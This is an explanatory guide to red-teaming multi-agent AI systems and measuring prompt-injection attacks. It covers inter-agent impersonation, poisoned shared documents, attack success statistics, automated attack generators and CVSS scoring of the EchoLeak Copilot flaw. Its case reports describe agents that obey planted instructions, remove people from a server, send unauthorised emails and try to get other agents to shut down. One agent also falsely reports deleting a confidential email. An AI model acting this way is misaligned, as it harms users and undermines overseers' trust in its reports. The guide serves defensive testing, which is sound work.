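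Agents can impersonate one another too. In many systems, an agent called the orchestrator divides up the work among the others. Microsoft uses the term "inter-agent trust escalation" for cases where a compromised agent claims a false identity or greater permissions and the orchestrator doesn't check. For high-risk systems, Microsoft recommends cryptographic credentials. Neither an agent's place in the workflow nor its own statement of its role should count as proof of identity.

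Even when an agent's identity is genuine, testers still need to check whose permissions it is using. Suppose an employee asks one agent to prepare a report, and that agent asks another to fetch the figures. The second agent might act with the employee's permissions, the first agent's or its own. Testers should trace the permissions through each hand-off and record which account the final tool call used. They should also repeat the request after the task has ended, because temporary permissions can last too long. OWASP gives the example of an agent that keeps an administrator role for 30 minutes after finishing its work.

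Messages between agents can carry planted instructions, just as outside emails can, and developers may have set up the agents to trust one another's messages more. In an OWASP scenario, which isn't tied to an actual incident, attackers take over a customer service agent and use it to send fraudulent requests to agents that process payments. The payment agents carry out the requests because they come from an agent they recognize. Testers can try a harmless version by putting marked instructions into one agent's output and checking whether the next agent acts on them.

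Agreement between agents can also be misleading. A researcher emailed two of the laboratory agents, claiming to be their real owner and to have lost the owner's accounts to an impostor. Both agents correctly rejected the story, but they checked it by messaging the Discord account that had supposedly been stolen, and each then took the other's agreement as confirmation. On another occasion, contact between the same two agents helped. One had refused a researcher's request to move a file, and the other had complied. After they exchanged summaries of their work, the first warned the second about the pattern, and both adopted a more cautious policy. Testing each agent alone would have missed both the shared mistake and the warning.

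### Why testing each agent alone can miss the failure

If the mailbox company replaced its assistant with three agents, one could read incoming mail, another search the archive, and the third send replies. When tested alone, the first agent might follow a stranger's instructions, but testers could rate this a minor weakness because it can only produce an odd summary. They could find no fault in the other two, which are meant to find documents and send messages when another agent asks. Once the agents are connected, however, the first could pass on the stranger's instructions, leading the second to find an internal document and the third to send it to the stranger.

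OWASP has a broader category for this, "harmful collaboration", in which each agent follows safe and valid instructions but the combined result is damaging. This can happen without an attacker. An agent can also invent a fact that other agents treat as reliable, so the error spreads through a series of decisions.

In one case in *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher acting as an attacker persuaded an agent they didn't own to help write a "constitution" for managing a Discord server and to keep a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could edit the document at any time, and later added instructions to it. After a reminder to consult the document, the agent tried to get other agents to shut down, removed people from the server and sent unauthorised emails. It also shared the link with another agent without being prompted, which gave the researcher a possible route to that agent too.

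Unlike the ServiceNow case, this one had no vendor to dispute the finding. The researchers had installed and configured the open-source software themselves, and they said they didn't mean to criticise an unfinished product. They thought better engineering could fix some of the failures. For example, storing the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's instructions would partly fix the impersonation problem on Discord. But they regarded prompt injection as a structural feature of these systems that authentication wouldn't remove.

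The agent in the constitution case could easily have passed a short test. The linked document contained nothing harmful at first, so an inspection of the agent's memory would have found an ordinary link. The agent might also have resisted a standard set of injection attempts. When another researcher used encoded text, images and fake system commands to try to get an agent to broadcast hostile instructions to others, it refused every time. The constitution attack worked because the instructions looked like rules the agent had helped to write, and because they changed after the agent had accepted them.

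Some failures appear only when agents share a channel, so a test of one agent with one user would miss them. One laboratory agent mistook its own earlier Discord messages for those of a second copy of itself, and began publicly posting its source code to compare with the supposed copy's. In another trial, a researcher told two agents to respond to each other's messages, and they kept going for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens.

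Testing every combination is rarely practical. Ten agents that can all contact one another have 90 possible sender-and-receiver pairs and 720 possible chains of three. Testers can start with each agent that reads untrusted text and trace the routes from it to any agent that can reach sensitive data, change records or send something out. They should take these routes from the live configuration rather than a diagram, which may omit connections that the platform makes automatically, as Now Assist does when it groups agents. Adding an agent after the test could open a new route.

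Microsoft reaches a similar conclusion from its own engagements. It warns that evaluating the model alone will not reveal inter-agent trust escalation or attacks that bypass approval without a human click. It also found a related problem within single sessions, where an attacker introduces information early and benefits from it several steps later. No individual step looks suspicious, and most of the systems Microsoft tested had no way to analyse the session as a whole.

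### Logs that don't show the cause

After a leak in a multi-agent system, the company may not be able to tell from the logs which agent caused it or whose text set it off. OWASP explains that agents often take on the permissions of the user or system that triggers them, so one operation can involve several identities and leave records in several places. Without a shared reference number, investigators may be unable to link those records. They also can't rely on repeating the request, because the agents may take different steps the next time.

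In the ServiceNow case, a log that recorded only user accounts would have shown an administrator copying restricted text into somebody's ticket. That record would be accurate but incomplete, and it could lead investigators to suspect the wrong person. They would also need the name of each agent, the request it received, the records it read and the tool it used. Bryan and colleagues recommend giving every agent a unique identifier, partly so that the audit trail can show which agent performed each action.

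Testers should check the actual state of the mailbox, file or database before they record an outcome, because an agent's own account of events can be wrong. One of the laboratory agents reported that it had deleted a confidential email, when it had only disabled its own access to the mailbox and the email remained on the provider's site. Testers can also test the logs by asking someone who didn't see the attack to use them to work out what happened. If that person can't trace the leak back to the planted text, that is itself a finding, because the company would have the same trouble after a real incident.

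### How the published lists divide these risks

Four publications offer lists that testers can use to check their scope. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) comes closest to a working manual, while the other three mainly name and sort risks. The guide has twelve threat categories, according to OODA Loop's *Agentic AI Red Teaming*. AppSec Adventures' *CSA Playbook Empowers Continuous Red‑Teaming of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) mentions memory poisoning, permission hijacking and multi-agent collusion among them, and notes that each comes with test scenarios, objectives and measures.

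The first edition of Microsoft's taxonomy, by Bryan and colleagues, lists 27 failure modes. It separates security failures from safety failures, which include harms such as biased treatment of users, and failures unique to agents from those that already existed in other AI systems. Microsoft added seven more failure modes in June 2026, after a year of tests. The division between new and existing failures could mislead a team that has already tested a chatbot and wants to concentrate on the new ones. The taxonomy classes indirect prompt injection and the poisoning of document stores as existing failures, yet Bryan and colleagues call indirect prompt injection potentially the most significant failure for agents, and Microsoft later found it the most reliable way into a system.

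In December 2025, OWASP published *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), which says its entries "are not theoretical risks" and names an incident for most of them. For example, it lists EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, under the hijacking of an agent's goal. It names no incidents for insecure communication between agents or for cascading failures. The evidence for those two was evidently thinner at the time, although the ServiceNow case, in which one agent recruited another, was already public.

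The AIVSS document has its own ten core risks. OWASP says that the Top 10 is largely based on them, but that the Top 10 concentrates on attackers' techniques and ways of failing, whereas AIVSS sorts weaknesses in the system so that assessors can score them. The table compares how three of the lists name the problems discussed above:

| Problem | Microsoft taxonomy | Agentic Top 10 | AIVSS core risks |
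|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned documents or memory | Targeted knowledge base poisoning; memory poisoning and theft | Memory and context poisoning | Agent memory and context manipulation |
| Excessive or borrowed authority | Incorrect permissions; inter-agent trust escalation | Identity and privilege abuse | Agent access control violation |
| False identities and forged messages | Agent impersonation; inter-agent trust escalation | Insecure inter-agent communication | Agent identity impersonation; agent orchestration and multi-agent exploitation |
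| Failures that spread | No separate entry | Cascading failures | Agent cascading failures |
| Actions that nobody can trace | Insufficient transparency and accountability; loss of data provenance | No separate entry | Agent untraceability |

The gaps matter if a supplier uses one list as its whole test plan. A team that works only from the Top 10 could skip the logs, since OWASP's comparison treats untraceability as a secondary aspect of other entries. A poisoned document store is also easy to overlook, because the title of the Top 10 entry that covers it mentions only memory and context. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains that the entry also covers RAG.

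The categories overlap, so the same finding can appear under several names. Assessors could reasonably classify the ServiceNow leak as goal hijacking, privilege abuse or insecure communication between agents. Comparing two suppliers by how many findings they report in each category would therefore be unwise. A report is more useful to the owner if it describes who planted the text, which account read it and where the data went. The owner can then add whichever label the company's records require.

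A ranked list of risks is a poor guide to what to test first. OWASP says it ranks the AIVSS risks from most to least severe by expert judgement, with tool misuse at the top and goal and instruction manipulation at the bottom. But in a December 2025 survey of contributors, printed in the same document, access control came first, followed closely by unsafe interaction with critical systems and goal and instruction manipulation. Cascading failures, third on the main list, ranked near the bottom of the survey, apparently because contributors saw them as a consequence of earlier failures. The survey's average scores were also fairly close together. A company whose agents can change financial records should test those agents first, even though OWASP's main list ranks unsafe interaction with critical systems seventh.

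## How many attempts make a finding: measuring attacks that work only sometimes

Once testers have chosen an agent and a route of attack, they have to decide how many times to try the attack. A language model may ignore the instructions in a hostile email on one try and follow them on the next, so the number of tries is part of the evidence.

If the mailbox assistant sends an internal document to a stranger even once, the testers have proved the leak is possible. The assistant can reach the document, the sending tool works, and nothing in between reliably stops the transfer. That may be enough to justify a repair, but it doesn't establish how often the leak would happen, because a tester could show the client the same leaked document after one attempt or a thousand.

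A test with no successes proves even less. The attack may have been weak, the testers may have stopped too soon, or the planted text may never have reached the model.

### Attempts, successes and rates

An attempt is one complete chance for the attack to work. A success is an attempt that reaches the goal the testers defined beforehand, and the attack success rate is successes divided by attempts. In the mailbox case, the 40 trials are the attempts and the 6 leaks are the successes.

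Small changes to these definitions can produce very different rates. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited a benchmark of injection attacks and rescored 258 recorded attack runs. Under the benchmark's original rule, an attack succeeded whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, which gave a success rate of 21.7%. But the user's own task often required the same tool. When Shaw checked what the agent had done with it, the rate fell to 1.2%. The mailbox testers would make the same mistake if they counted every email the assistant sent, including its ordinary replies.

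The number of attempts can be wrong too. In the benchmark's original software, 39 of the 43 attack texts never reached the agent, yet each one counted as an attempt. If the mailbox company's spam filter caught the testers' email, the testers could run 40 trials, see no leaks, and learn nothing about the assistant. They should check the logs to confirm that the assistant read the email.

### What 6 successes in 40 can support

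The mailbox testers observed six leaks in 40 trials, a rate of 15%, but another 40 trials might produce four leaks or nine. A confidence interval gives the range of underlying rates that fit the result reasonably well. The Wilson interval is a common choice for small samples. At the 95% level, it effectively adds about two successes and two failures to the results, which gives a centre of (6 + 1.92) / (40 + 3.84), or 18%. With a margin of 11 percentage points on each side, the interval runs from about 7% to 29%.

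Attackers can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to the observed rate and to both ends of the interval:

| Underlying rate | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 7% | 30% | 52% | 77% |
| 15% | 15% | 56% | 80% | 96% |
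| 29% | 29% | 82% | 97% | 99.9% |

The testers' uncertainty is considerable for a single attempt, because the highest rate is four times the lowest. It matters much less over 20 attempts, because a leak is then probable at any of the three rates. The attacker may need to send only one email. If it stays in the mailbox and employees ask for 20 summaries, the assistant has 20 chances to follow its instructions.

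Running four times as many trials would only halve the width of the interval. With 24 successes in 160 trials, it would run from about 10% to 21%. The extra work is worthwhile only if the result could change a decision. An owner who would remove the sending tool at either 7% or 29% already has enough information.

The same arithmetic limits what testers can conclude from a clean result. If an attack's true success rate were 6%, 50 independent trials would all fail about 4.5% of the time. Zero successes in 50 trials therefore don't rule out a rate of nearly 6%, and at that rate 20 attempts would produce at least one success about 71% of the time. After a run of failures, the upper limit on the success rate is roughly three divided by the number of trials, so it takes about 300 straight failures to bring the limit down to 1%.

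These figures describe what happens once somebody attacks, not how likely the company is to suffer a leak in a given year. That likelihood also depends on how many strangers will try, which trials can't establish. Estimating that number requires evidence from outside the tests.

### When attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. Suppose instead that the mailbox attack works only when an employee words the request in a certain way, and that 15% of employees always word it that way. The average success rate per attempt is 15% whether the testers try 20 randomly chosen employees once each or one randomly chosen employee 20 times. But the first test would succeed at least once about 96% of the time, and the second only 15% of the time, because the other 19 attempts would repeat the first result.

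Published results show a similar effect. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, in which strong attacks on that older Anthropic model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. From the 4.7% rate, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts, which is fairly close, and 99% for 100, which is far too high. The most likely explanation is that the benchmark mixes situations where attacks soon succeed with others where most further attempts also fail.

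Its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, followed the same pattern when it operated a computer through a graphical interface. VentureBeat reports that, without safeguards, the attack success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. The formula would have predicted 98% after only 20 attempts.

Trials in a company can also depend on one another because of the model's settings. If developers have set the model to choose the most probable token every time, 40 identical trials may give little more information than one trial. Testers should vary what would vary in real use, such as the employee's wording, the other emails in the mailbox and the documents that a search returns. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a test that measures each attack against a varied set of conversation histories, because the attacker doesn't know which conversation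 the planted text will enter.

### Attackers who learn from failure

An attacker who rewrites the email after each failure changes the chance of success from one attempt to the next. The mailbox testers' 15% applies to one email, and somebody who kept improving it might do much better. *AutoPI* (2026), which presents an automated attacker of this kind, argues that a fixed set of attacks measures resistance only to those attacks, and a real attacker has no reason to keep to them. It recommends stating the number of attempts behind each rate. NIST also advises evaluators to adapt their attacks, because new attacks may work on systems that resist the known ones.

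*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026), a study of attacks on agents and training against them, tested both fixed attacks and a program that revises its attacks. One target was a 27-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to resist injection. Fixed attacks succeeded against it about 0.5% of the time on AgentDojo, a public test bed of everyday agent tasks. The program, which revised its attack up to 248 times per task, succeeded on 30% of tasks.

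Persistence doesn't explain the whole difference. The 30% comes from 40 tasks that He and colleagues selected because fixed attacks had already succeeded on them against another, unprotected model. The program could also see every tool call the agent made, whereas a stranger who emails the mailbox assistant sees only what it sends back. But the program used a small model to write its attacks, and a more capable attacker might have succeeded on more tasks.

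Large contests show how much the success rate per attempt can differ from the eventual result. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in which people made 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models. A little over 60,000 succeeded, or about 3%. Yet when the organisers built a benchmark from the contest's data, the success rate was near 100% for every agent they tested. A vendor could accurately quote the first figure and a critic the second, but the second is the better warning for the owner of an assistant that anyone can email, because attackers can reuse texts that have worked elsewhere.

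Repeated attempts can also expose the attacker. Two hundred strange emails from one address might alert someone, especially if the company monitors failed tool calls. A success rate after 200 attempts describes a realistic threat only if the attacker could make that many before anyone intervened.

### Thousands of attacks, few techniques

Automated tools can produce thousands of successful attacks, but the main experiment by He and colleagues gives clients reason to doubt that a large total means a thorough test. The researchers ran two published tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. Both tools train a model to write attacks by rewarding it for each one that works.

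PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks at least once and produced 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282. He et al. then trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B to resist each collection and tested them on the 40 selected AgentDojo tasks with three attack methods that neither copy had seen. They recorded the result of the most successful method against each copy. Attackers hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 19 of the 40 tasks and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's collection in 11.

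He et al. attribute the gap at least partly to repetition. Once a tool finds a technique that overrides the user's request, it can earn more rewards by reusing it on other tasks. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it could satisfy such a check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on the resulting attacks might learn to resist thousands of versions of a few techniques and remain vulnerable to others.

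The counts fit this account. PISmith averaged about 19 successes for each task it broke, compared with 23 for RL-Hammer, so PISmith's larger total came from breaking more tasks rather than from attacking each one in more ways. For a more direct check, He and colleagues used one language model to sort the attacks by technique and another to grade how well those techniques explained a separate set of attacks. RL-Hammer's score levelled off early, and PISmith's stopped improving or declined after the first two of nine stages.

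The evidence is still thin. The 95% Wilson intervals for 19 out of 40 (about 33% to 63%) and 11 out of 40 (about 16% to 43%) overlap. Shaw calculates that a test needs 62 attacks on each version of a system for an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 60% to 35%, and He and colleagues had fewer tasks and a smaller gap. They repeated the comparison with a second model and a second training method. PISmith's collection gave the worse result in three of the four combinations, but apart from 19 against 11, the differences were only one or two tasks. Nobody has compared the grading model's scores with human judgements, and He and colleagues don't claim that repetition is the only cause.

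A third result supports their explanation. Their own tool earns an extra reward when a successful attack uses a technique missing from its collection. It produced 8,299 successful attacks against Qwen3-4B, more than either of the other two tools, and training on them gave the lowest hijacking rate in all four combinations. A large collection is therefore not harmful in itself, but its size is a poor guide to how many techniques it contains.

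### Counting findings

Zorz (2026) argues in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that when a vendor says it tested an agent against thousands of successful attacks, buyers can fairly ask how many were really the same attack.

The mailbox testers have one finding, supported by 6 successes in 40 attempts. If they had written 30 versions of the email and 12 had worked, they would still have one finding, provided that every successful version leaked a document through the same permissions and the same repair would stop them all. They would have a second finding if the assistant also changed a supplier's bank details at a stranger's request, because the consequence is different and removing the email tool wouldn't prevent it.

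The number of techniques still belongs in the evidence, because it affects which repairs are likely to work. A company that plans to filter incoming email or retrain the model needs to know whether the 12 successful versions used one technique or five. If they all used one, a filter built around it could stop all 12 and still miss an email that uses another. The number of techniques hardly matters if the company removes the assistant's access to internal documents while the assistant handles outside mail.

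Testers can also merge too many attacks into one finding. "The model is susceptible to prompt injection" could cover every successful attack in a report and give the owner nothing specific to fix. A sensible test is whether one change to the system would prevent the consequence in every grouped case. Testers can apply this test without deciding how a low success rate should affect a severity score, a question that is particularly difficult with the "attack complexity" measure in CVSS.

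### Published rates and one company's assistant

An owner might hope to avoid repeated trials by looking up the assistant's model in a benchmark. *FrontierBreach*, from the security vendor PromptArmor, covers many of the latest models. It combines tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, with attacks based on ones PromptArmor's researchers had found in real systems. The attackers' goals include stealing data, deploying ransomware and manipulating systems without authorisation.

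Attacks succeeded in 34.9% of test cases across the original 21 models. The leaderboard now has 22 models, with rates from 2.4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 91.4% for xAI's Grok 4.5. The rate is 7.6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Both rates have margins of about four percentage points either way, so another round of tests could easily reverse their order.

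The leaderboard is labelled "k=5", which normally means five runs of each case. A reader comparing it with another benchmark should check whether the score counts each run separately or counts a case as broken if any of the five succeeds. If each run independently has a 10% chance of success, the first method would give an expected score of 10% and the second about 41%.

PromptArmor has a commercial interest in showing that models are vulnerable, and it promotes the benchmark partly on how often its attacks succeed. Choosing attacks that work is a good way to find weaknesses, but it means the average doesn't show how often a typical attacker would succeed.

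*Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026), a 14-model study from October, takes a different approach to comparison, which it describes as adaptive and based on isolated variables. Isolating a variable means changing one thing and holding the rest constant. An owner choosing between two models for the mailbox assistant needs to test both with the same tools, permissions and emails. If the tools changed along with the model, the owner couldn't tell which had caused a difference in the results.

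Other recent tests of business agents give quite different rates:

- Dingeto and Leeney (2026), of the software company StackOne, built 215 scenarios around 24 services such as Gmail and Salesforce. Success rates ranged from 32% to 81% across eight models with no added protection.
- Cohen and Segal (2026), in *ENT-IPI Bench*, used 147 workplace scenarios, and all eight of their models failed in the majority.
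- Gray Swan ran a public contest with over 272,000 attempts on 13 models, where rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. An attack counted only if it also hid the hijacking from the user.

These rates differ partly because the tests used different models, attackers and definitions of success. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many claims about which system is safer rest on comparisons of unlike things. Developers' own figures can also be hard to compare. VentureBeat contrasts OpenAI's score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5 with Anthropic's 31.5% for one of its models. OpenAI's figure measures resistance to known attacks, so higher is better. Anthropic's figure is the success rate per attempt, across 129 browser environments, for an attacker that adapted as it went, so lower is better.

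The choice of attacker can also favour one model over another. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan recorded 85 sequences of agent activity and replayed each on the model under test, starting from the point where the planted text appeared. Gray Swan had trained its automated attacker against Claude models, and a replay can make a different model behave unexpectedly. The report therefore advises caution when comparing models.

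A deployment adds its own tools, data and permissions, and these can matter more than the choice of model. In the tests that VentureBeat reported, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but attackers eventually succeeded in most cases when it used a graphical interface. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), another benchmark study, notes that its attacks fit the tools and records of one simulated environment and would need redesigning for a real one.

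A model with a 2.4% benchmark rate might leak far more often when used in the mailbox assistant, if an attacker found wording suited to that company's mail and documents. The owner can use a benchmark to shortlist models, but still needs to run trials on the assistant itself.

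## Scoring prompt injection with CVSS

After the trials, the testers rate what they found. Many will use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), because their clients already rank ordinary software flaws with it. An assessor makes a set of judgements about a flaw, and a formula turns them into a score from 0 to 10. The formula is fixed, but assessors can disagree in their judgements. For example, Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, gave the same prompt injection flaw in Microsoft's Copilot scores 1.8 points apart.

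### How version 3.1 produces a score

Both of them used CVSS version 3.1, from 2019. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* defines eight base metrics, which describe the flaw itself. All but one have numerical weights:

| Base metric | What the assessor judges | Values and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close the attacker must get | Network 0.85; adjacent network 0.62; local 0.55; physical 0.2 |
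| Attack complexity | Whether success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control | Low 0.77; high 0.44 |
| Privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85; low 0.62; high 0.27 (0.68 and 0.5 for the last two if scope changes) |
| User interaction | Whether anyone besides the attacker must take part | None 0.85; required 0.62 |
| Scope | Whether the damage reaches something under a different security authority | Unchanged or changed; selects the formula |
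| Confidentiality, integrity and availability (three metrics) | How badly the attack exposes data, corrupts data or interrupts the service | High 0.56; low 0.22; none 0 |

The first four metrics give the exploitability sub-score:

Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges × interaction

The last three give a combined figure for the damage, *B*:

*B* = 1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)

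If scope is unchanged, impact is 6.42 × *B*, and the base score is impact plus exploitability. If scope has changed, impact is 7.52 × (*B* − 0.029) − 3.25 × (*B* − 0.02)¹⁵, and the base score is 1.08 times the sum of impact and exploitability. In both cases, the score is capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place, so 8.51 becomes 8.6. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are Medium, those from 7.0 to 8.9 are High, and those from 9.0 to 10 are Critical.

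The weights are less exact than they look. FIRST's working group sorted real vulnerabilities into severity levels by judgement, then worked with the accountancy firm Deloitte to adjust the formula until it roughly reproduced those levels. The group accepted errors of up to half a point, so by its own account, a combination of metrics it considered High could score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3.

### EchoLeak and its two scores

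EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can draw on a user's mail, files and chats. An outsider could send an email with hidden instructions that could make Copilot leak internal data. Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) lists chat histories, documents and SharePoint content among the data at risk. The security company Aim Security found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and announced it in June. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it maliciously.

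The flaw's public identifier, or CVE number, is CVE-2025-32711. In November 2026, its record in GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, contained two scores: 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from NVD. Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) also gives 7.5 as NVD's score. Some other databases are out of date. Enginsight's *CVE-2025-32711* attributes the 9.3 to NIST, and vuln.today's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) labels it as NVD's rating. CVEFeed's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a snapshot from June 2025, confirms that Microsoft's score was the only one on the record that month, which probably explains the misattribution. Anyone quoting a score should check who gave it and when.

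A score should come with its vector, a line of abbreviations that lists the assessor's choices, such as "S:C" for changed scope. Written out in words, the two vectors for EchoLeak are:

| Metric | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | Network |
| Attack complexity | Low | Low |
| Privileges required | None | None |
| User interaction | None | None |
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
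| Loss of confidentiality | High | High |
| Loss of integrity | Low | None |
| Loss of availability | None | None |

The first four choices are identical. Both assessors judged that an attacker could work over a network, with low complexity, no privileges and no user interaction, so both have the same exploitability:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

They also agreed that the loss of confidentiality was high and that the service stayed available. NVD found no loss of integrity, so *B* is 0.56. It also left scope unchanged, so impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595, and the total of 7.482 rounds up to 7.5.

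Microsoft judged that scope had changed and that the loss of integrity was low. That makes *B* equal to 1 − (0.44 × 0.78) = 0.6568. Impact is 7.52 × 0.6278 minus a correction of about 0.004, which gives 4.717. The base score is 1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) = 9.292, which rounds up to 9.3.

Scope accounts for more of the gap than integrity does. Changing only scope in NVD's vector gives 1.08 × (3.993 + 3.887) = 8.510, which CVSS rounds up to 8.6. Changing only integrity gives 4.217 + 3.887 = 8.104, which rounds up to 8.2.

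The two judgements that Microsoft and NVD agreed on are also open to question. A user may have had to ask Copilot something before the attack could work, and prompt injection often fails. The next table shows what happens to each score if an assessor counts the user's question as interaction, treats the attack as highly complex, or does both:

| Judgement about the attack | With Microsoft's scope and impacts | With NVD's scope and impacts |
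|---|---|---|
| No interaction, low complexity (as published) | 9.3 | 7.5 |
| Interaction required, low complexity | 8.2 | 6.5 |
| No interaction, high complexity | 7.5 | 5.9 |
| Interaction required, high complexity | 6.9 | 5.3 |

The scores range from Medium to Critical for the same flaw and the same technical facts. Two of them are 7.5 for quite different reasons, so two assessors who both report 7.5 may not agree on anything else.

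### What the vulnerable component is

To judge scope, an assessor must decide which component is vulnerable and where its security boundary lies. FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) defines the vulnerable component as the one that has the flaw and that somebody would patch. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak in its Copilot service, so Copilot fits this definition better than the language model inside it.

The guide's advice on software libraries supports this choice. An assessor scoring a library alone has to assume a reasonable worst case, because nobody knows how other developers will use it. Once the library is part of a product, the product needs its own score, which can be zero if it never uses the faulty function. A language model's susceptibility to planted instructions is similar, because the harm depends on what the product connects the model to.

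It is harder to decide whether the stolen data was under a different security authority, meaning a mechanism that defines and enforces who may access what. SharePoint has its own permissions and serves many programs besides Copilot. If SharePoint counts as a separate authority, the flaw in Copilot exposed data outside Copilot's boundary, so the scope changed. This is probably the best argument for Microsoft's choice.

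NVD's choice is also well supported. Copilot was supposed to read the user's files, and it reached them with access it already had. FIRST's guide describes an application that gives users restricted access to resources it shares with other components. If an attacker exploits the application to reach more of those resources, scope doesn't change, because a valid path across the boundary already existed. Under the guide, SQL injection also usually leaves scope unchanged if the web application and its database share credentials. By analogy, misusing Copilot's legitimate access to SharePoint leaves scope unchanged.

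The guide's examples favour NVD, but not decisively, because they weren't written with an assistant in mind that searches much of a company's software on one person's behalf. Neither assessor gives reasons in the public record, but NVD's habits may explain its choice. In a comparison of scores for another flaw, NVD replaced a scope of "changed" with "unchanged" and noted that nobody had identified a security boundary being crossed. Microsoft's one-sentence description of EchoLeak mentions only that an attacker could disclose information over a network. An analyst relying only on that sentence would find no sign of a crossed boundary or altered data.

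The description mentions a leak but no altered data, which matters for integrity, the metric for whether information remains trustworthy. NVD's position simply follows the description, while Microsoft may have reasoned that an attacker who steers Copilot also corrupts its answers. FIRST's guide has an example with the same vector and score as NVD's, in which a web server reveals an administrator's password to a stranger. The guide tells the analyst to score only the loss of confidentiality unless the attacker is known to have somewhere to use the password. Integrity would deserve a rating above none if the testers had seen planted text alter a summary that an employee relied on.

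Microsoft's later scores don't settle the argument. Three more Copilot flaws have almost identical public descriptions of command injection that discloses information, but their scores differ. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists one at 9.3, with the same choices Microsoft made for EchoLeak. The flaw in STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26164* (2026) scored 7.5, with the choices NVD made for EchoLeak. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-24299* (2026) lists the third at 5.3, with interaction required and high complexity, though Microsoft's separate severity label is still Critical. The flaws may have differed technically, or Microsoft may have changed how it scores them. The descriptions are too short for customers to tell which.

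### Whether a routine question is user interaction

News reports called EchoLeak a "zero-click" flaw because the victim didn't have to open an attachment or follow a link, but a zero-click attack can still require some user interaction. According to posts reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the hostile email could sit unread until somebody asked Copilot a routine question and Copilot retrieved it. The Next Web says Copilot processed the planted text automatically, with no interaction. Field Effect is more cautious, saying the attack bypasses "most user action".

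Under version 3.1, user interaction is required if a separate user, or a process that a user starts, must take part "in some manner", even if the user does nothing careless. By this definition, an ordinary question counts as interaction if the attack can't proceed without one, which would reduce Microsoft's score to 8.2 and NVD's to 6.5.

When a prompt injection takes effect only after a user asks the assistant a question, the literal wording of CVSS 3.1 fits "required" better than "none", the only other value for User Interaction. An assessor might reasonably feel that the resulting deduction shouldn't apply, because it is meant for attacks that need a victim's cooperation and this victim is only doing their job. People ask an assistant questions all day, so the attacker can simply wait, and neither care nor security training would help the user avoid the attack.

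In the mailbox case, every trial began when an employee asked for a summary, so the testers should record user interaction as required. If the company sets the assistant to summarise new mail automatically every morning, the attack no longer needs an employee's request. That change alone would raise the score from 6.5 to 7.5, with the other metrics kept at the values NVD chose.

A 2026 Copilot flaw called SearchLeak required a more obvious action, one click on a link. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored it 6.5 and NVD scored it 7.5, so this time the vendor's score was lower. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) attributes Microsoft's score to the required interaction. If Microsoft and NVD scored every other metric the same way, a disagreement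 about interaction would explain the whole difference.

### Whether unreliable success is complexity

The mailbox attack worked in 6 of 40 trials. CVSS version 3.1 rates attack complexity as low when an attacker "can expect repeatable success", and as high when the attacker can't succeed at will and must put measurable effort into preparing or carrying out the attack. One of FIRST's examples of high complexity is an attacker who must repeat an exploit to win a race condition, where the exploit works only if two events in the software happen in the right order. The mailbox attack looks rather similar, since it would usually have to be repeated before it worked.

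The attacker in the mailbox case makes hardly any effort, however, because every summary is another chance for the same email to cause a leak, and a leak becomes probable after about 20 summaries. Whether success is repeatable therefore depends on whether the assessor considers a single summary or a few weeks of ordinary use. CVSS version 3.1 has no numerical threshold for either.

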